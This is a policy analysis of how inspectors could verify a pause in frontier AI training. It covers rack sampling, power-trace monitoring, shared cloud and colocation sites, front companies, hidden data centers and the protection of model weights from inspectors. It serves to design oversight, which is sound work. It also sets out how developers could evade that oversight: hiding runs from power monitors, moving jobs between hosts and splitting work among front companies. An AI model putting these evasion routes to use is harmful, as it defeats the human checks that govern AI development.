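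| Average time between visits | 3.3 days on 6,000 racks | 30 days on 670 racks | 90 days on 223 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 49% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 10 days | 28% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 30 days | 11% | 63% | 95% |
| 90 days | 4% | 28% | 63% |

The IAEA would call the fast run an abrupt diversion and the slow one a protracted diversion. If inspectors arrived during the fast run and picked three racks at random, they would have about a 99 percent chance of picking at least one of the 6,000 involved. But they would probably arrive after it had ended. The slow run leaves plenty of time for visits but involves only 3 percent of the racks.

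This suggests basing timeliness goals for a pause on how quickly the racks could finish a run. The IAEA sets a shorter deadline for material that is closer to being usable in a weapon, and it assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. Inspectors should likewise assume that the developer has its code and data ready. The 6,000 idle racks could then finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about eight hours, so the inspectorate needs an alarm within an hour or two of someone restoring power. For 67 running racks, a deadline of a week or two would still let inspectors stop the run by about the halfway point.

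How long the evidence lasts also matters. An inspector can still find a broken seal a month later, but once a rack has gone back to serving customers, nothing visible from the aisle shows that it was used for a hidden run. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes making the evidence last by having each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, at moments the developer couldn't predict. Inspectors could collect the fingerprints after the run had ended. With one fingerprint every ten days on average, 95 percent of the chips used in a 30-day run would hold at least one.

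Shavit calculated that 771 chip inspections a year, for an owner of 100,000 chips, would give a 90 percent chance of catching every run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days. For runs slightly above 10²⁶ operations, 60 inspections a year would be enough. The scheme needs special logging software on the chips and inspectors who can tell whether anyone has tampered with the software, so it would not help with a pause that began this month.

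### Residents and continuous instruments

Detection depends on both how often inspectors visit and how many racks they check, because a visit during the run helps only if they check one of its racks. Frequent small checks are more efficient than infrequent large ones. Inspectors who visited every ten days and checked 340 racks each time would have a 94 percent chance of detecting the 67-rack run, and would check about 1,020 racks a month. If they visited every five days and checked 80 racks each time, they would have a 95 percent chance while checking only 480 racks a month.

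Residents can spread the checks out further. Checking twelve racks a day, or 360 a month, gives them a 95 percent chance of catching the same run before it finishes. The large visits are wasteful because they often find several of the run's racks on the same day, when one would be enough. At this rate, residents would find the 67-rack run after about ten days on average, and would have a 95 percent chance of finding the 670-rack run within three days. Some checks have to take place at night and on weekends.

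Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest in *Verification for International AI Governance* that inspectors might be needed intensively at first and only intermittently afterward. They would return for hardware changes, random checks and challenge inspections, while automatic sensors monitored for tampering. This arrangement suits sealed, idle halls better than running ones, where the instruments are still unproven.

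Continuous monitoring covers the days between inspectors' visits, but it can still miss a hidden run. The power-trace software that Kimpson and colleagues tested caught 44 percent of the best-disguised runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours, and 87 percent within a full day.

Those figures rise more slowly than a simple calculation would suggest. The software misses the run in 73 percent of five-minute traces, so if the traces were independent, it would miss the run in all twelve traces from an hour only about 2 percent of the time. But one flagged trace can't count as a detection, because a false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces about three false flags a day. The disguise also hides some runs much better than others. Of 200 simulated runs, the software flagged 15 in no more than 2 percent of their traces, which is close to the false-alarm rate. Another week of readings from the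 same meter might do little to reveal those runs, but a resident inspector's random check would still have its usual chance of finding them.

### Where the calculations can fail

All these formulas assume that the developer cannot predict or influence which racks are drawn. A computer should draw them after the developer has submitted a final record of what each rack is doing. The IAEA does something similar at plants that make nuclear fuel. Operators submit their data to an electronic mailbox almost as they produce it, and inspectors arrive at random and on short notice to compare the data with what they find at the plant. At a data center, the developer could file a list every hour of which jobs are running on which racks, which would prevent it from inventing an explanation after learning which racks the inspectors had picked.

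Inspectors can also make a random sample less effective themselves. Suppose they save time by checking 34 whole rows of ten racks instead of 340 scattered racks. If the hidden run fills seven rows, the chance of picking at least one of them is about 27 percent, compared with 95 percent for the scattered racks. The inspectors check the same number of racks, but after the first rack in a row, the other nine add almost no information.

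A developer that learns of a check in time can move the work. If it were warned of half of the random visits, one visit every ten days would catch a 30-day run 78 percent of the time. If it were warned of every visit, adding visits would hardly help, which is another reason to use resident inspectors. The IAEA uses simultaneous inspections to prevent operators from lending material to one another. Inspectors could similarly visit Sites B and C while others draw racks at Site A, so that the developer couldn't hide a job by moving it between sites.

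Better still, with tamper-evident records of each rack's work, inspectors could check a random rack at a random hour from the previous month. The number of checks stays about the same, roughly 350 a month for the 67-rack run.

Training more slowly on fewer racks does little to hide a run, because inspectors have more chances to find a run that lasts longer. If a developer uses a third of the racks for three times as long, daily random sampling has the same overall chance of finding the run. Shavit compared runs stretched to as much as 100 times their original length and found that the detection probability fell by less than 5 percent. Inspectors have to keep sampling for the whole period, however, and they will usually find the slower run later.

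If the pause allows small training runs, an inspector who finds a rack training on the second day hasn't found a violation, because the developer could say the run was about to stop. Shavit's calculation therefore covers only runs at least twice the legal limit, which leave plenty of evidence from after they passed it. To catch smaller violations, inspectors can set their own threshold at half the legal limit, but this requires about twice as many checks.

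Any fixed sampling plan becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. A capability that took 670 racks at the start of the pause would take 223 after one year and 74 after two. To keep a 95 percent chance of catching a hidden run, inspectors would have to raise their sample from 35 racks to 104 and then to 309. Faster chips have the same effect if the pause lets the developer install them. Inspectors should therefore review the significant quantity at least once a year. A pause that also restricted research on algorithms, as the draft treaty proposes, would slow the fall in required computing, but checking compliance with that restriction is much harder than inspecting racks.

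### How much certainty deterrence needs

Inspection can prevent a hidden run without being certain to catch it. Let G be what the developer expects to gain from a successful run and L what it would lose if inspectors caught the run and stopped it. Cheating is worthwhile on average if (1 − P) × G is greater than P × L, so the developer has reason to comply when

P > G / (G + L).

If a developer would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from an undetected run, a detection probability above 50 percent is enough to deter it. If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold falls to 20 percent, which is also the IAEA's lowest standard level. A developer that needs several hidden runs must avoid detection in all of them. With a 50 percent chance of detection per run, it would complete three in a row only one time in eight.

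The argument is weaker when the expected gain is very large. If a developer thought a new model was worth 19 times the penalty, inspectors would need a detection probability above 95 percent. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) also argues that inspectors should aim higher when someone believes a frontier model brings great benefits, because that person is much more likely to attempt evasion. In that paper's model, 99 percent detection takes only about 1.4 times as many inspections as 95 percent.

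Detection deters much less if it comes after the run has finished, because the developer keeps the model and is certain of its gain, G. The expected loss is P × L, so if G is larger than the penalty L, no detection probability will deter the developer. This is the strongest reason to base timeliness goals on how fast the developer could finish a run rather than on how often visits are convenient.

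The formula also assumes that the developer knows the odds of being caught and weighs them rationally. A real developer might be overconfident, or might cheat because it thinks its competitors already are. Baker argues that weak verification increases the incentive to break an agreement before others do. The inspectorate can help by publishing its overall rate of checks while keeping each draw secret.

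Competitors and the public want to know how likely it is that a developer with a clean record has cheated. The answer depends partly on how likely they thought cheating was before the inspections. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance of a hidden run should lower that to about 0.6 percent if inspections that had a 95 percent chance of detecting one find nothing. If the inspections had only a 50 percent chance of detecting it, the estimate should still be about 5 percent. Inspections that are enough to deter a developer may therefore not be enough to reassure its rivals.

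### Racks that are not on the list

Every sample comes from the declared list, so the 95 percent figure applies only to runs on the listed machines. An inspectorate that reports the figure should state this limit in the same sentence.

Nuclear history suggests that a determined cheater would avoid the listed machines. Baker (2023) found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq planned to do so but dropped the plan after bombing destroyed other equipment it needed. States that wanted weapons built secret facilities instead, and the IAEA's earlier system, designed mainly for declared sites, repeatedly failed to find them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency began investigating undeclared facilities mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies.

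Searching for hidden computing takes far more inspections than sampling sites from a list. In the case most favorable to the evader, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* estimates that a run of 10²⁵ operations could fit on 13 hidden sites of 16 chips each. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them within two years would require about 24,000 inspections a year, somewhat fewer than the 30,000 workplace inspections that the US safety agency OSHA carries out annually. This estimate assumes that inspectors never overlook a cluster once they are inside the right building. If the evader put 2,048 chips at a single site, 329 inspections a year would be enough.

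Production records can roughly limit how many chips a hidden run could use. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips made worldwide to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is ten times the 100,000 accelerators in the example run, so the limit is too high to rule out even a very large hidden run. The survey nevertheless describes a secret site with 100,000 high-end chips as difficult to conceal.

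A hidden site might look ordinary. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a run on 100,000 chips under the sea is technically feasible, but that the chips would need so much hands-on maintenance that an evader would have easier options. The evader could use a mine, where technicians can reach the machines, or an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract little attention.

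## Inspecting a developer's machines in shared buildings

The sampling calculations assume that the list of declared racks stays the same between checks. This is reasonable at Site A, where moving a rack takes a crew and a truck. But at Site B the host operator can shift the developer's work to different racks within minutes, and at Site C the developer can rent the cage next door. At Sites B and C, the inspectors also need help from a company that has not agreed to pause.

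### Who controls each part of a site

A data center's power, building, machines and cables can each have a different owner (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)*). The table shows the usual division, though contracts vary.

| | Developer's own campus | Leased hall | Colocation cage | Cloud region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Developer | Landlord | Landlord | Host |
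| Power and cooling | Developer | Landlord or developer | Landlord | Host |
| Racks and accelerators | Developer | Developer | Developer | Host |
| Network | Developer | Developer inside the hall | Developer inside the cage, landlord between cages | Host |
| Scheduler | Developer | Developer | Developer | Host assigns machines, developer assigns jobs to them |
| Encryption keys | Developer | Developer | Developer | Usually developer, though the host may store them |

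In a cloud region, inspectors need the host's records to see which machines the developer had and when, and the developer's scheduler records to see which jobs ran on them. Developers normally encrypt their weights and customers' data with keys that the host's staff cannot use, so a host may know that an account used 200 racks but be unable to read what those racks computed.

### Where the leading developers' machines are

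OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. They rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Even a site as large as Site A may therefore belong to a company other than the developer using it. At New Carlisle, Indiana, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates the computers' power at 1,037 megawatts, slightly more than Site A's.

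OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, involves even more companies. According to the data center directory Baxtel, Lancium owns the campus, and Crusoe built eight buildings there and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the chips. An inspector who wanted to seal a breaker there might need permission from three companies besides OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had dropped a further expansion at Abilene and had more than half a dozen other American sites under development.

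Google is both a host and a developer. Epoch AI notes that its computing is split among Google DeepMind, other internal uses and outside cloud customers. If Google DeepMind paused, inspectors would face all the problems of a shared building, and the host's records would come from the developer's parent company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a proposal to use computing providers as intermediaries between governments and AI companies, argues that a company should not be able to escape the rules by classifying its own use as internal.

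SpaceX is also both an AI developer and a supplier of computing to a rival, Anthropic. It owns Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center at 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's deals with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Thousands of racks could therefore change customers during a year-long pause for ordinary business reasons.

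Developers rent sites of very different sizes. Deutscher (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy. A month later, Uko (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted smaller sites too, of 20 to 30 megawatts. At 140 kilowatts a rack, such a site would hold about 140 to 210 racks, making it two to three times the size of Site C.

Some contracts are not yet tied to a building. Anthropic had contracted 15 gigawatts of computing by October 2026, but *How AI is powered* (2026), an analysis by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, estimates that only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of it was tied to specific sites. A tenant's declaration should therefore list its contracts as well as its addresses, or inspectors will not know where to expect new machines.

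### What changes for the inspectors

The host must agree to the inspection unless a statute or warrant compels it. A developer that expects to pause should write the host's consent into its hosting contracts beforehand, because a host has little reason to let inspectors in once its other customers start to worry. The agreement should cover every company that controls part of the building, since permission to enter a hall is of limited use if another firm controls the electrical room.

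A host can reassign capacity quickly. Its software moves a job by starting the same program on another rack and loading the model from storage. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit link can carry in under three minutes, and that may be less time than an inspector needs to walk to the rack.

A seal also provides less information at Site B than at Site A. It can show that one rack at Site B stayed off, but nothing about a rack that the developer rented in another state the same afternoon. Developers do rent on a large scale at short notice. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At an assumed price of $5 per accelerator-hour, the example run of nine million accelerator-days would cost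 about $1.1 billion, less than a quarter of that sum, and the smallest breach, 454,000 accelerator-days, about $54 million.

Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among different chips and cloud companies, as Forlini describes. A developer with such a system could move a hidden run away from any host that began to question it. But the system's records would give inspectors a single list of the developer's work across all its hosts, which they could compare with each host's records.

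### Drawing the boundary at Site B

Suppose the cloud region has ten halls of 500 AI racks each. The developer uses 700 of the 5,000 racks. During the pause, it keeps 200 to serve customers and wants to give back the other 500.

The inspectors first have to decide what counts as Site B. They need three lists from the host:

- the racks assigned to the developer, with their positions and serial numbers
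- every account that the developer, its subsidiaries or its contractors control, in all of the host's regions
- the storage and network links those accounts use

A list of the developer's racks goes out of date as soon as the host moves a job. A list of the developer's accounts stays valid when jobs move, but it doesn't include accounts opened by front companies. Inspections should also cover storage, because a hidden run has to save its checkpoints somewhere, possibly in a different building from the accelerators.

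Five pairs of inspectors could count the 700 racks in about two working days. They also need access to the host's spare parts, because technicians may repair the developer's racks with parts from the same shelves they use for other customers. If the inspectors tracked only parts labeled for the developer, they could miss accelerators that leave the site recorded as another customer's repairs.

### Separating the developer's racks

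The host can physically separate the developer's work without moving any racks, by clearing other customers' jobs out of one hall and part of a second and moving the developer's jobs in. The developer's 700 racks would then be all those in the first hall and 200 in the second, where a fence can divide them from the remaining 300. The host also needs to give the 700 racks their own network switches and power meters. Inspectors can then use seals, cameras and meters much as they would at Site A. The rearrangement might take weeks, since some customers will be in the middle of long jobs and their contracts may entitle them to notice.

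Logical separation leaves every rack where it is. The host changes its software so that the developer's accounts can use only the listed racks and no other accounts can use those racks. This could take hours instead of weeks. Inspectors can test the separation by having the developer request an unlisted rack and having someone request a listed rack from an ordinary customer account. The software should refuse both requests.

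That test shows only that the rule worked at the time, because the host's administrators can change it afterward. The host should therefore send its log of rule changes to the inspectorate every hour, and two people should have to approve any change that affects the developer.

The host can also cap the developer's accounts at 200 racks across all its regions. This cap partly replaces a seal, and it covers machines the inspectors have never seen. It is an example of enforcement, one of four roles that *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes for computing providers, along with security, record keeping and verification. The cap does not bind other hosts, so each has to apply its own.

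### Reading the allocation and billing records

An allocation record shows which account had which rack and for what period. Inspectors can use these records to add up a developer's rack-hours. In a 30-day month, 200 racks provide 144,000 rack-hours. If the host's records show that the developer used 180,000, it had the equivalent of 50 extra racks for the whole month.

The host should also be able to account for all 3.6 million rack-hours that the region's 5,000 racks provide each month, assigning each rack-hour to the developer, another customer, its own use, repairs or idle time. If the total came up 50,400 rack-hours short, 70 racks could have run all month without appearing in the records.

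Bills are a useful second source because the finance department and the developer's accountants keep their own copies. But a bill may not match actual use. Large customers often pay a fixed fee for reserved machines whether they use them or not, and a host can give away computing as credits. The developer could also buy through a reseller, whose name would be on the invoice. Inspectors therefore also need the usage logs, which they should compare with the electricity meters for each hall.

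*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that hosts could probably distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference using information they already have. The proposal is only a conceptual model, so inspectors would still have to test a host's classification on jobs they already knew to be training or inference.

### Following the racks that the developer gives up

The developer will want to give the 500 racks back rather than keep them sealed, because leaving them idle would cost about $4.3 million a day in lost rent at $5 an hour for each accelerator. But once the host has rented the racks to other companies, the inspectors can no longer ask for them to stay off and must instead confirm that the new users are real and independent of the developer.

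This creates a gap in the sampling plan. To catch a 67-rack run with 95 percent probability, inspectors would check about 31 of Site B's original 700 racks. After the release, about 22 of those 31 would belong to other customers, and the inspectors might have no right to examine them, though they can still check who is using each one.

The host can first give every customer a code number and list the numbers of those that received the released racks. An accounting firm bound to secrecy then looks up their names. It checks who owns each company, whether it was a customer before the pause and whose bank account pays the bill, and it tells the inspectors only which companies fail. The firm should look most closely at newly formed companies that rent dozens of racks. Banks already run similar identity checks on their customers.

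A developer might divide a run among ten front companies with seven racks each, so that each looks small. The ten front companies would then have to exchange corrections. Cloud providers keep their customers' networks apart by default, so heavy traffic among ten supposedly unrelated customers should be visible in the provider's network records.

Inspectors can also test whether a customer controls the rack assigned to it. They choose a time, ask the customer to stop its work on the rack for one minute, and watch whether the rack's power draw falls. The test doesn't work if the host is helping the developer, because the host could pass the request on to the developer. The test also needs the customer's cooperation, so inspectors would have to use it sparingly.

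A genuine customer can still defeat the purpose of a pause. If only one company has promised to stop training, a rival may rent the 500 racks and train a frontier model on them. The inspectors could then truthfully report that the developer kept its promise, even though the accelerators were still being used for training. If a government order covered every developer, the host would also have to check what the new tenant was doing.

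### Protecting the other customers

A cloud region may hold records from hospitals, banks and government agencies. Inspectors only need to confirm that most of these customers are who they say they are, which does not require reading their data. A resident inspector at Site B should have an escort outside the developer's area, and her copy of the floor plan should show code numbers. Cameras should cover the fenced area and its doors but not the neighboring aisles.

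A tap on a shared cable would copy other customers' traffic, so the host has to separate the developer's traffic first and let the inspectors tap only that. Inspectors should put fast power meters only on the developer's racks unless another customer agrees. For the rest of the hall, a slow meter that gives hourly totals is enough for the power balance.

Even the allocation records are commercially sensitive, because they show how fast a customer is growing. The host can keep them on a computer at the site, where inspectors can search them but not copy them. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals and usually restrict data about companies much less. Confidentiality clauses in the host's contracts may be the bigger obstacle, and renegotiating them all could take months.

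### Site C: cages in a colocation building

At Site C the developer owns its 70 racks and keeps them in locked steel-mesh cages. Suppose they fill four cages in a building that can supply 30 megawatts to a dozen tenants. The landlord cannot reassign the racks through software, so a physical count is more informative than at Site B, and two inspectors can finish it in a day.

The inspectors check that the cage's mesh continues above the ceiling tiles and below the raised floor, since a cage that stops at the tiles is a poor barrier. They then seal the cage doors. If the racks are supposed to be idle, the inspectors also seal about 14 breakers, some of which may be in an electrical room that serves other tenants. The landlord has to confirm that each breaker feeds only the developer before anyone locks it off.

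The landlord sells space, power and cooling, and knows nothing about the workload. Its records cover who entered the building, what they delivered, how much electricity each cage used and which cables run between cages. It usually charges for those cables, called cross-connects, so it has a list. Inspectors should trace each one from the developer's cages, because a cable to a neighboring cage might lead to racks that the developer rents under another name.

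Inspectors can look for AI racks without entering other tenants' cages, because many of these racks have coolant pipes that are often visible through the mesh. The landlord can list every cage that uses more than one megawatt, the draw of about seven AI racks, and say who rents it. It should also list all the developer's leases in its other buildings.

Inspectors can get evidence of what running racks compute only from the developer's job records or their own instruments, because the developer controls its whole system inside the cage and no cloud company keeps a second set of allocation records.

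Site C is too small for a resident inspector, but if inspectors visit at random, once a month on average, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one visit will fall within a three-month run on its 70 racks. However, the front-desk guards may call the tenant before admitting anyone. The landlord should agree to admit inspectors without that call and let them keep their own power meter outside the cage, where the developer's staff cannot reach it.

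Many colocation companies also employ technicians who do small jobs for tenants, such as pressing a reset button. The inspectorate could hire them to photograph a seal if an alarm goes off at 2:00 a.m. The colocation company depends on the developer's rent, so an inspector should still examine the seal on her next visit.

### What cloud auditors check today

Hosts already admit outside auditors. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank that uses a cloud company for a critical function must have a contract that lets the bank, its auditors and its supervisors inspect the cloud company's premises. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. Banks sometimes share one audit team, so the host has fewer visits to accommodate.

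European supervisors can also inspect the most important hosts directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 technology companies as critical to finance, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and the colocation company Equinix. Like the EU's competition officials, they can enter these companies' premises and seal rooms and records. This is a close legal precedent for Sites B and C, but the supervisors check whether the host itself is secure and can recover from a failure, while inspectors during a pause would use the host's records to check on its customer.

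Security certifications are more common and less intrusive. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm tests controls that the host's managers have described, such as who holds a badge and who approves software changes. The more demanding version covers several months. ISO 27001 certification confirms that a company has a system for managing information security. FedRAMP, a program for US federal agencies, relies on assessments of a cloud service's security controls. None of the three normally requires anyone to count accelerators, find out what a customer is computing or check that two customers are separate companies.

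A pause inspectorate could still use the auditors' work. If auditors have confirmed that the host logs every change to its allocation software and that no single employee can erase the log, inspectors have better reason to trust it. They should check which buildings and systems the audit covered, because the host largely decides its scope.

Government cloud regions are a precedent for dedicated space. Amazon has run one in the United States since 2011, staffed by American citizens, and Microsoft has physically separate data centers for government customers. They show that a host can run part of its business separately. But they are designed to keep outsiders away from a customer's data. They do not stop that customer from renting more machines in an ordinary region, which is what inspectors would worry about during a pause.

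### Three ways to inspect a shared site

The inspectors can ask for dedicated halls for the length of the pause, rely on the host's attestations (signed statements about the developer's use) while checking a sample of them, or inspect the whole region. The table compares the three options at Site B, using the assumed rent of $5 an hour.

| Approach | Main cost | Disruption | What it leaves unverified |
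|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated halls | About $4.3 million a day in lost rent if 500 racks stay sealed | Other customers' jobs move once, and the racks are unavailable until the pause ends | Machines rented in other regions or from other hosts |
| Host attestations with inspectors' checks | Staff time for auditors, inspectors and the host's engineers | Low, though new customers have to prove who they are | False host records, and front companies that pass the identity check |
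| Whole region | About 14 working days for ten inspectors to count 5,000 racks, plus any new instruments | High, because inspectors enter every customer's halls | Other regions and hosts, and what other customers compute unless they accept instruments |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would in effect require the third approach everywhere. It would allow more than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators, or the equivalent, only in monitored facilities, no matter who rented them. That would close the gap left by front companies, but access to every hall would not by itself show inspectors what the chips are computing. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect forbidden training. They also warn that on-site inspections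 may seem intrusive. That objection is stronger when most of the inspected companies have made no commitments.

Attestations are easy to obtain, but their value depends on the host's honesty, and a host with a financial stake in its tenant is less credible. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic and that Amazon held an estimated share in the mid-to-high teens. Both companies also compete with Anthropic and buy its products, according to Forlini, so their interests are mixed. Inspectors should give more weight to evidence that such a host would find hard to falsify, such as readings from the inspectors' own power meters and statements from the new customers.

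The right approach also depends on the length of the pause. For a six-day halt, like OpenAI's in September, sealing the 500 racks would lose about $26 million in rent, and checking new tenants would hardly be worth the trouble. Sealing them for a year would lose nearly $1.6 billion, so in a long pause the developer should instead keep its 200 running racks in a fenced area and release the rest, with a cap on its accounts and regular checks on who took the racks. Inspectors should be allowed to inspect the rest of the region if the rack-hours don't balance or a new customer turns out to have no business of its own.

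## Protecting trade secrets and model weights from inspectors

Inspectors who can enter every hall, read job records and attach instruments could help a competitor or a foreign government steal what they see. A developer might refuse inspections for that reason alone. The risk depends on which secrets the inspectors need to see.

### What could leak

| Secret | Do inspectors need to see it? | How it could escape | What a leak would cost |
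|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No, if trusted machines on the site can check samples of the work | A drive, a stolen login or a compromised instrument | The whole model, with no way to recall the copies |
| Training code and methods | Rarely; job records usually show enough | Memory, notes, an overheard conversation, a photographed screen | Part of the developer's lead over competitors |
| Cluster layout | Yes, in detail | Floor plans, laser scans, photographs, notes | A design to copy, and a map for thieves or saboteurs |
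| Compute totals | Yes | Memory, notes, power readings, the inspectors' own publications | Clues to the size and timing of the next model |
| Customer data | No | Network taps, stored traffic, screens | Broken contracts, privacy claims and lost customers |

Weights are the most valuable of these secrets. They are too large for an inspector to memorize or write down, but an installed instrument could transmit the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model. If each picture from the 240 cameras in Site A's idle halls took up 500 kilobytes, the cameras would send about 520 gigabytes a day, and the weights would be about as large as four days of pictures. Someone who took over the cameras and connected them to the developer's storage could hide the theft in the cameras' ordinary traffic. The inspectors' network therefore must not connect to the developer's at any point.

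Ideas are much smaller than model weights. An inspector could remember a page of notes on how the developer prepares its training data. If that method cut the computing needed for a large training run by a tenth, it would save a competitor about $110 million of the example run's $1.1 billion cost.

Compute totals are hard to keep confidential because inspectors need them and may have to publish some of them. Anthropic cites compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that it shows to evaluators but does not publish.

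### The developers' case

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 ways to attack the systems that hold weights. It recommended keeping copies on a few tightly controlled systems and reducing the number of people with access. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says the top two of the report's five security levels are meant to withstand highly sophisticated attackers, including states. Developers are still trying to reach those levels. Inspections would add people whom the developer did not hire and cannot dismiss, contrary to the recommendation to reduce access.

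Insiders have already stolen AI secrets. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors said that he pasted material into a notes application and converted it to PDFs to avoid detection, and that a colleague scanned his badge so he would appear to be in the office while he was in China. Google took about a year and a half to notice, even though it had hired him and monitored him. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

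An inspectorate would also hold several competitors' secrets in one place, making it a better target than any one of them. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants around the world.

Attackers also target AI evaluators. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up about $600,000 of usage over three weeks before METR noticed. In May, other attackers, who may have wanted access to frontier models, searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up their logins. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some output from private models. It believes no attacker reached that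 output, but it learned of the flaw from an outside researcher.

A pause would make theft even more damaging. If every American developer stopped training, a foreign government could recruit one resident inspector to obtain the weights of the best model. That government, which never agreed to stop and whose data centers nobody inspects, could continue training from where the developer stopped. The inspections would then have helped it advance the frontier they were meant to hold back. No court could undo that, and any fine or damages would be small compared with the harm.

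### Inspection and espionage in Iraq

The United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy its banned weapons. Iraq hid evidence, and the UN commission in charge, UNSCOM, had no intelligence service of its own, so it took help from governments that did. Scott Ritter, one of its chief inspectors, later described working with American, British and Israeli intelligence to intercept the communications of the Iraqis who were moving the evidence.

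The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections for three years to listen to Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge. Technicians hid antennas in the relay stations that carried pictures from the inspectors' cameras. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the report made that accusation much harder to dismiss. UNSCOM's inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and they never returned.

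UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor in Iraq, employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors. UNMOVIC resumed inspections in November 2002.

Developers have good reason to cite this case, because a domestic inspectorate would face the same temptation. Intelligence agencies would like to know what the leading AI companies can do, and the inspectorate would like tips about hidden data centers. UNMOVIC's rule would let the inspectorate accept tips without giving anything in return. The relay stations also show why the developer needs the right to examine everything inspectors install.

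### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most detailed rules for letting inspectors answer a question without exposing unrelated secrets. Any member may request a challenge inspection of a suspect site in another member's territory. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to chemicals that matter under the treaty. It may also have the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has withheld is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it can lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rules were tested only in practice runs during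 that time.

Nuclear inspectors have had to inspect plants without seeing all the equipment. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind panels, saying it needed to protect their design. After months of negotiation, the IAEA agreed that the centrifuges could stay covered if inspectors could see the pipes and valves around them. This let inspectors check where the uranium went without learning how the centrifuges worked.

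The same approach suits Site A. The developer can cover screens, whiteboards and a new cooling design, as long as no cover hides a space big enough for a rack, or any cable or pipe leading into such a space. Covering the inside of a rack interferes more with the inspection, because the inspector can't look there for an undeclared network card. She could ask the developer to move the sensitive part, or look only at the side with the connectors.

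Random selection of rooms also weakens the evidence. If inspectors could enter only 10 of the 14 halls, they would miss an undeclared cluster in one hall 29 percent of the time. Three independent selections would reduce that to about 2 percent, as long as the developer could not move the cluster between them.

Inspectors also see less if they follow an agreed route through the building. In 1983, six countries with an interest in centrifuge plants agreed that IAEA inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking and follow a set path. The two-hour wait was acceptable because rearranging the pipes to make bomb-grade uranium would take longer. The operator of a running data hall can change the software in minutes, so inspectors there need a much shorter wait and a random route.

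The developer can send an escort on every patrol as long as the escort doesn't slow the inspector down, the same condition the IAEA sets. Employees are unlikely to report a hidden run in front of the escort, so inspectors also need a private room on site and a phone number staff can call from home.

### Instruments that give only an answer

An instrument can measure something secret and report only whether it passes. The OPCW's portable chemical analyzer has a "blinded" mode that compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and shows only the matches, which keeps a plant's other ingredients secret.

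From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a similar method for inspecting plutonium from dismantled weapons. Detectors measured the plutonium inside a closed container, and an electronic barrier reduced the results to red or green lights. The inspector learned whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and above an agreed mass, without seeing measurements that might reveal a warhead's design.

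At Site A, a detailed power trace could reveal to a competitor how long each training or inference step takes. A sealed box beside the rack could analyze the trace and send out only one signal an hour, indicating whether the power draw matched the declared work. But to resolve an anomaly, the resident inspector needs to know what happened and when it began, and she could not learn either from the signal. The box should therefore keep the full trace for a few months under two locks, one belonging to the developer and one to the inspectorate, so that they can open it together after an alarm. A developer's refusal to open it should count as a refusal of access.

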